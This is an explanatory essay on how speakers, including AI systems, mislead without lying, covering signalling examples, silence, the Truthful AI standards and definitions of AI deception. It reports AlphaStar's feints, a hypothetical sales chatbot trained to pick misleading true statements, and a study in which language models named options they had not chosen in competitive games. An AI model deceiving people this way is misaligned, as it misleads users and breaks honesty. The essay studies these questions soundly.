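The same is true of sentences. Suppose Tom bought aspirin at the pharmacy this morning. He can truthfully say this whether or not the pharmacy is still open. Before he tells Nora, Bob and Ann, each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is open. Nora expects Tom to mention the aspirin only if the pharmacy is still open. Bob thinks Tom hates giving bad news and will mention it only if the pharmacy is shut. Ann thinks Tom tells everyone about his shopping.

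| Listener | Chance Tom would say it if open | Chance Tom would say it if shut | Belief that the pharmacy is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Bob | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ann | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Tom has misled Nora if the pharmacy is shut, and Bob if it is open. He could avoid misleading either of them by saying plainly whether it is open, as long as they understood and trusted him. But if he said "The pharmacy is shut", a fourth listener might conclude that it had gone out of business.

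We can turn this into a general argument:

1. Whatever a speaker says leaves some questions unanswered.
2. So some falsehood, q, is compatible with what he says.
3. There could be a listener who trusts him and expects him to use those words only if q is true.
4. That listener would conclude that q is true.
5. So anyone who says anything could mislead some possible audience.

So no property of the speaker alone, such as honesty or never making an error, could guarantee that no possible listener would be misled. But the argument has the same weakness as the diagonal proofs, where we choose the correct answers after seeing what a model says. Here we choose the listener after hearing what the speaker says, and real people may not have the odd expectations this requires.

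A speaker could do better by adapting to each listener. Olga, who knows everything, would know what Nora and Bob expected and could choose different words for each. But even she would fail with a man who had no opinion about the pharmacy and would conclude that it was open whatever she said, even if she said nothing. We might reasonably blame him rather than her. A useful standard would therefore have to specify which listeners count.

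A more realistic condition is that the listener is right about how the speaker chooses what to say. If Nora is right that the representative picks trials at random, and half of the drugs he describes work, then about 64 per cent of the drugs for which he reports a favourable trial will work. She will sometimes believe that a useless drug works, but the way he chooses trials won't make her overconfident.

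### What listeners infer from silence

In a signalling game, sending nothing can be a signal too. Suppose Tom has promised to ring Nora if the pharmacy shuts early. If he falls asleep and doesn't ring, she will conclude that it is open, although he has asserted nothing.

In a similar example from Grice, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job by writing only that his English is excellent and he attends regularly. Readers expect the teacher to mention any talent the pupil has, so they infer that he is bad at philosophy. This inference could be wrong if the teacher didn't know that the job was in philosophy.

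Rogers and colleagues treat silence as a separate way to deceive, in which someone fails to correct a belief they know is false. They cite a 1999 experiment by Schweitzer and Croson in which participants negotiated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who didn't ask a direct question never learned about the fault.

A chatbot that declines to answer when it is unsure avoids errors, but users may misunderstand its silence. Suppose people ask it about 1,000 pairs of medicines, of which 100 interact dangerously. It warns them about 60 of these and doesn't mention interactions for the other 940 pairs, because it isn't certain. Forty of those 940 pairs, or about 4 per cent, are dangerous. Users who expect a warning about every dangerous pair will think none of the 940 are dangerous. The chatbot could prevent this by saying it doesn't know whether the medicines interact.

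### Standards for truthful AI

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) is an early and detailed proposal for AI truthfulness standards. It distinguishes broad truthfulness, which includes not misleading people with true statements, from narrow truthfulness, which only requires avoiding falsehoods. Evans and colleagues would like systems to be broadly truthful but think this standard is too vague to enforce. Narrow truthfulness is easier to judge because it doesn't depend on why a system made a statement or how a particular listener reacted. It also almost always lets a system stay silent.

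Another option is to require honesty, meaning that a system says only what it believes. But it is hard to tell what a system believes, or whether it believes anything. Training that rewards both honesty and useful falsehoods could also produce a system that believes the falsehoods.

Evans and colleagues don't expect any system to be perfectly truthful, so they propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard takes into account the information the system had and what AI could do at the time.

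Avoiding negligent statements is different from never asserting a falsehood. If a chatbot repeats the wrong hours from a pharmacy's website that it has good reason to trust, its answer is false but not negligent. If it guesses a stranger's birthday and happens to be right, its answer could still count as negligent because it was so likely to be false. Evans and colleagues accept that a true statement can be negligent, since their full name for such statements is "negligent suspected-falsehoods".

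Their standard doesn't directly forbid the report about one favourable trial, but they suggest that users protect themselves by asking further questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. Nora could ask the representative, or a chatbot in his place, how many trials there were and how he chose this one. A truth-only speaker would have to answer truthfully or decline, and declining would make her suspicious. She could also ask whether she would change her mind if she researched the drug for a day, or whether independent auditors would judge that the speaker had misled her.

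When truth-only speakers create false impressions, those impressions are easier to correct, because the speakers can't lie to protect them. This seems a good reason to want such speakers even though they can mislead. But Nora has to think to ask, and the speaker has to know the answer. A cautious chatbot might decline to predict how a day's research would affect her opinion, and she couldn't tell whether it was hiding something or didn't know.

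### Deception without intention

To avoid relying on a model's beliefs or intentions, Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" as a false statement that is strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure to make it true. Under this definition, a true statement can't be a lie, even if it misleads.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception more broadly, as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to achieve some outcome other than truth. Under this definition, a system doesn't have to literally have beliefs or goals, or even make a statement. One of the paper's examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which learned to send troops to an area as a distraction when it wasn't going to attack there.

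Suppose a company trains a chatbot to sell medicines and blocks every false sentence it produces. Training will favour whichever true sentences sell the most medicine, and these may well be reports of favourable trials. The chatbot would be deceiving its customers by Park and colleagues' definition, even if nobody at the company intended this and the chatbot had no intentions.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, also define deception without mentioning intention. They adapted their definition from research on animals, which can deceive without knowing it. Roughly, a signal is deceptive if a receiver acts on what it means to them, that meaning is false, and the sender benefits.

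Taylor and Bergen tested 18 language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, in games with two players and two options, A and B. The model chose an option and then wrote a message to the other player, who chose next. Taylor and Bergen did not instruct it to deceive. In a competitive game, the model could gain by making the other player expect the wrong option. In a control game, neither player could win points. Each model played each version 144 times, and the researchers counted how often its message named an option it hadn't chosen.

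All 18 models did this at least some of the time. Eleven did it significantly more often in the competitive game than in the control game, though this effect held up for only four models after correcting for multiple comparisons. Eleven also did it more often when the message came early enough to influence the other player than when it came too late. This suggests many of the false messages weren't random mistakes, at least in these games.

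Adding the reminder "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced false messages in eight of the models. But the researchers counted a message as a misrepresentation only if it clearly named the wrong option. If a model had chosen B and written "I have often done well with A", which might be true, they would not have counted it, even if it had misled the other player.
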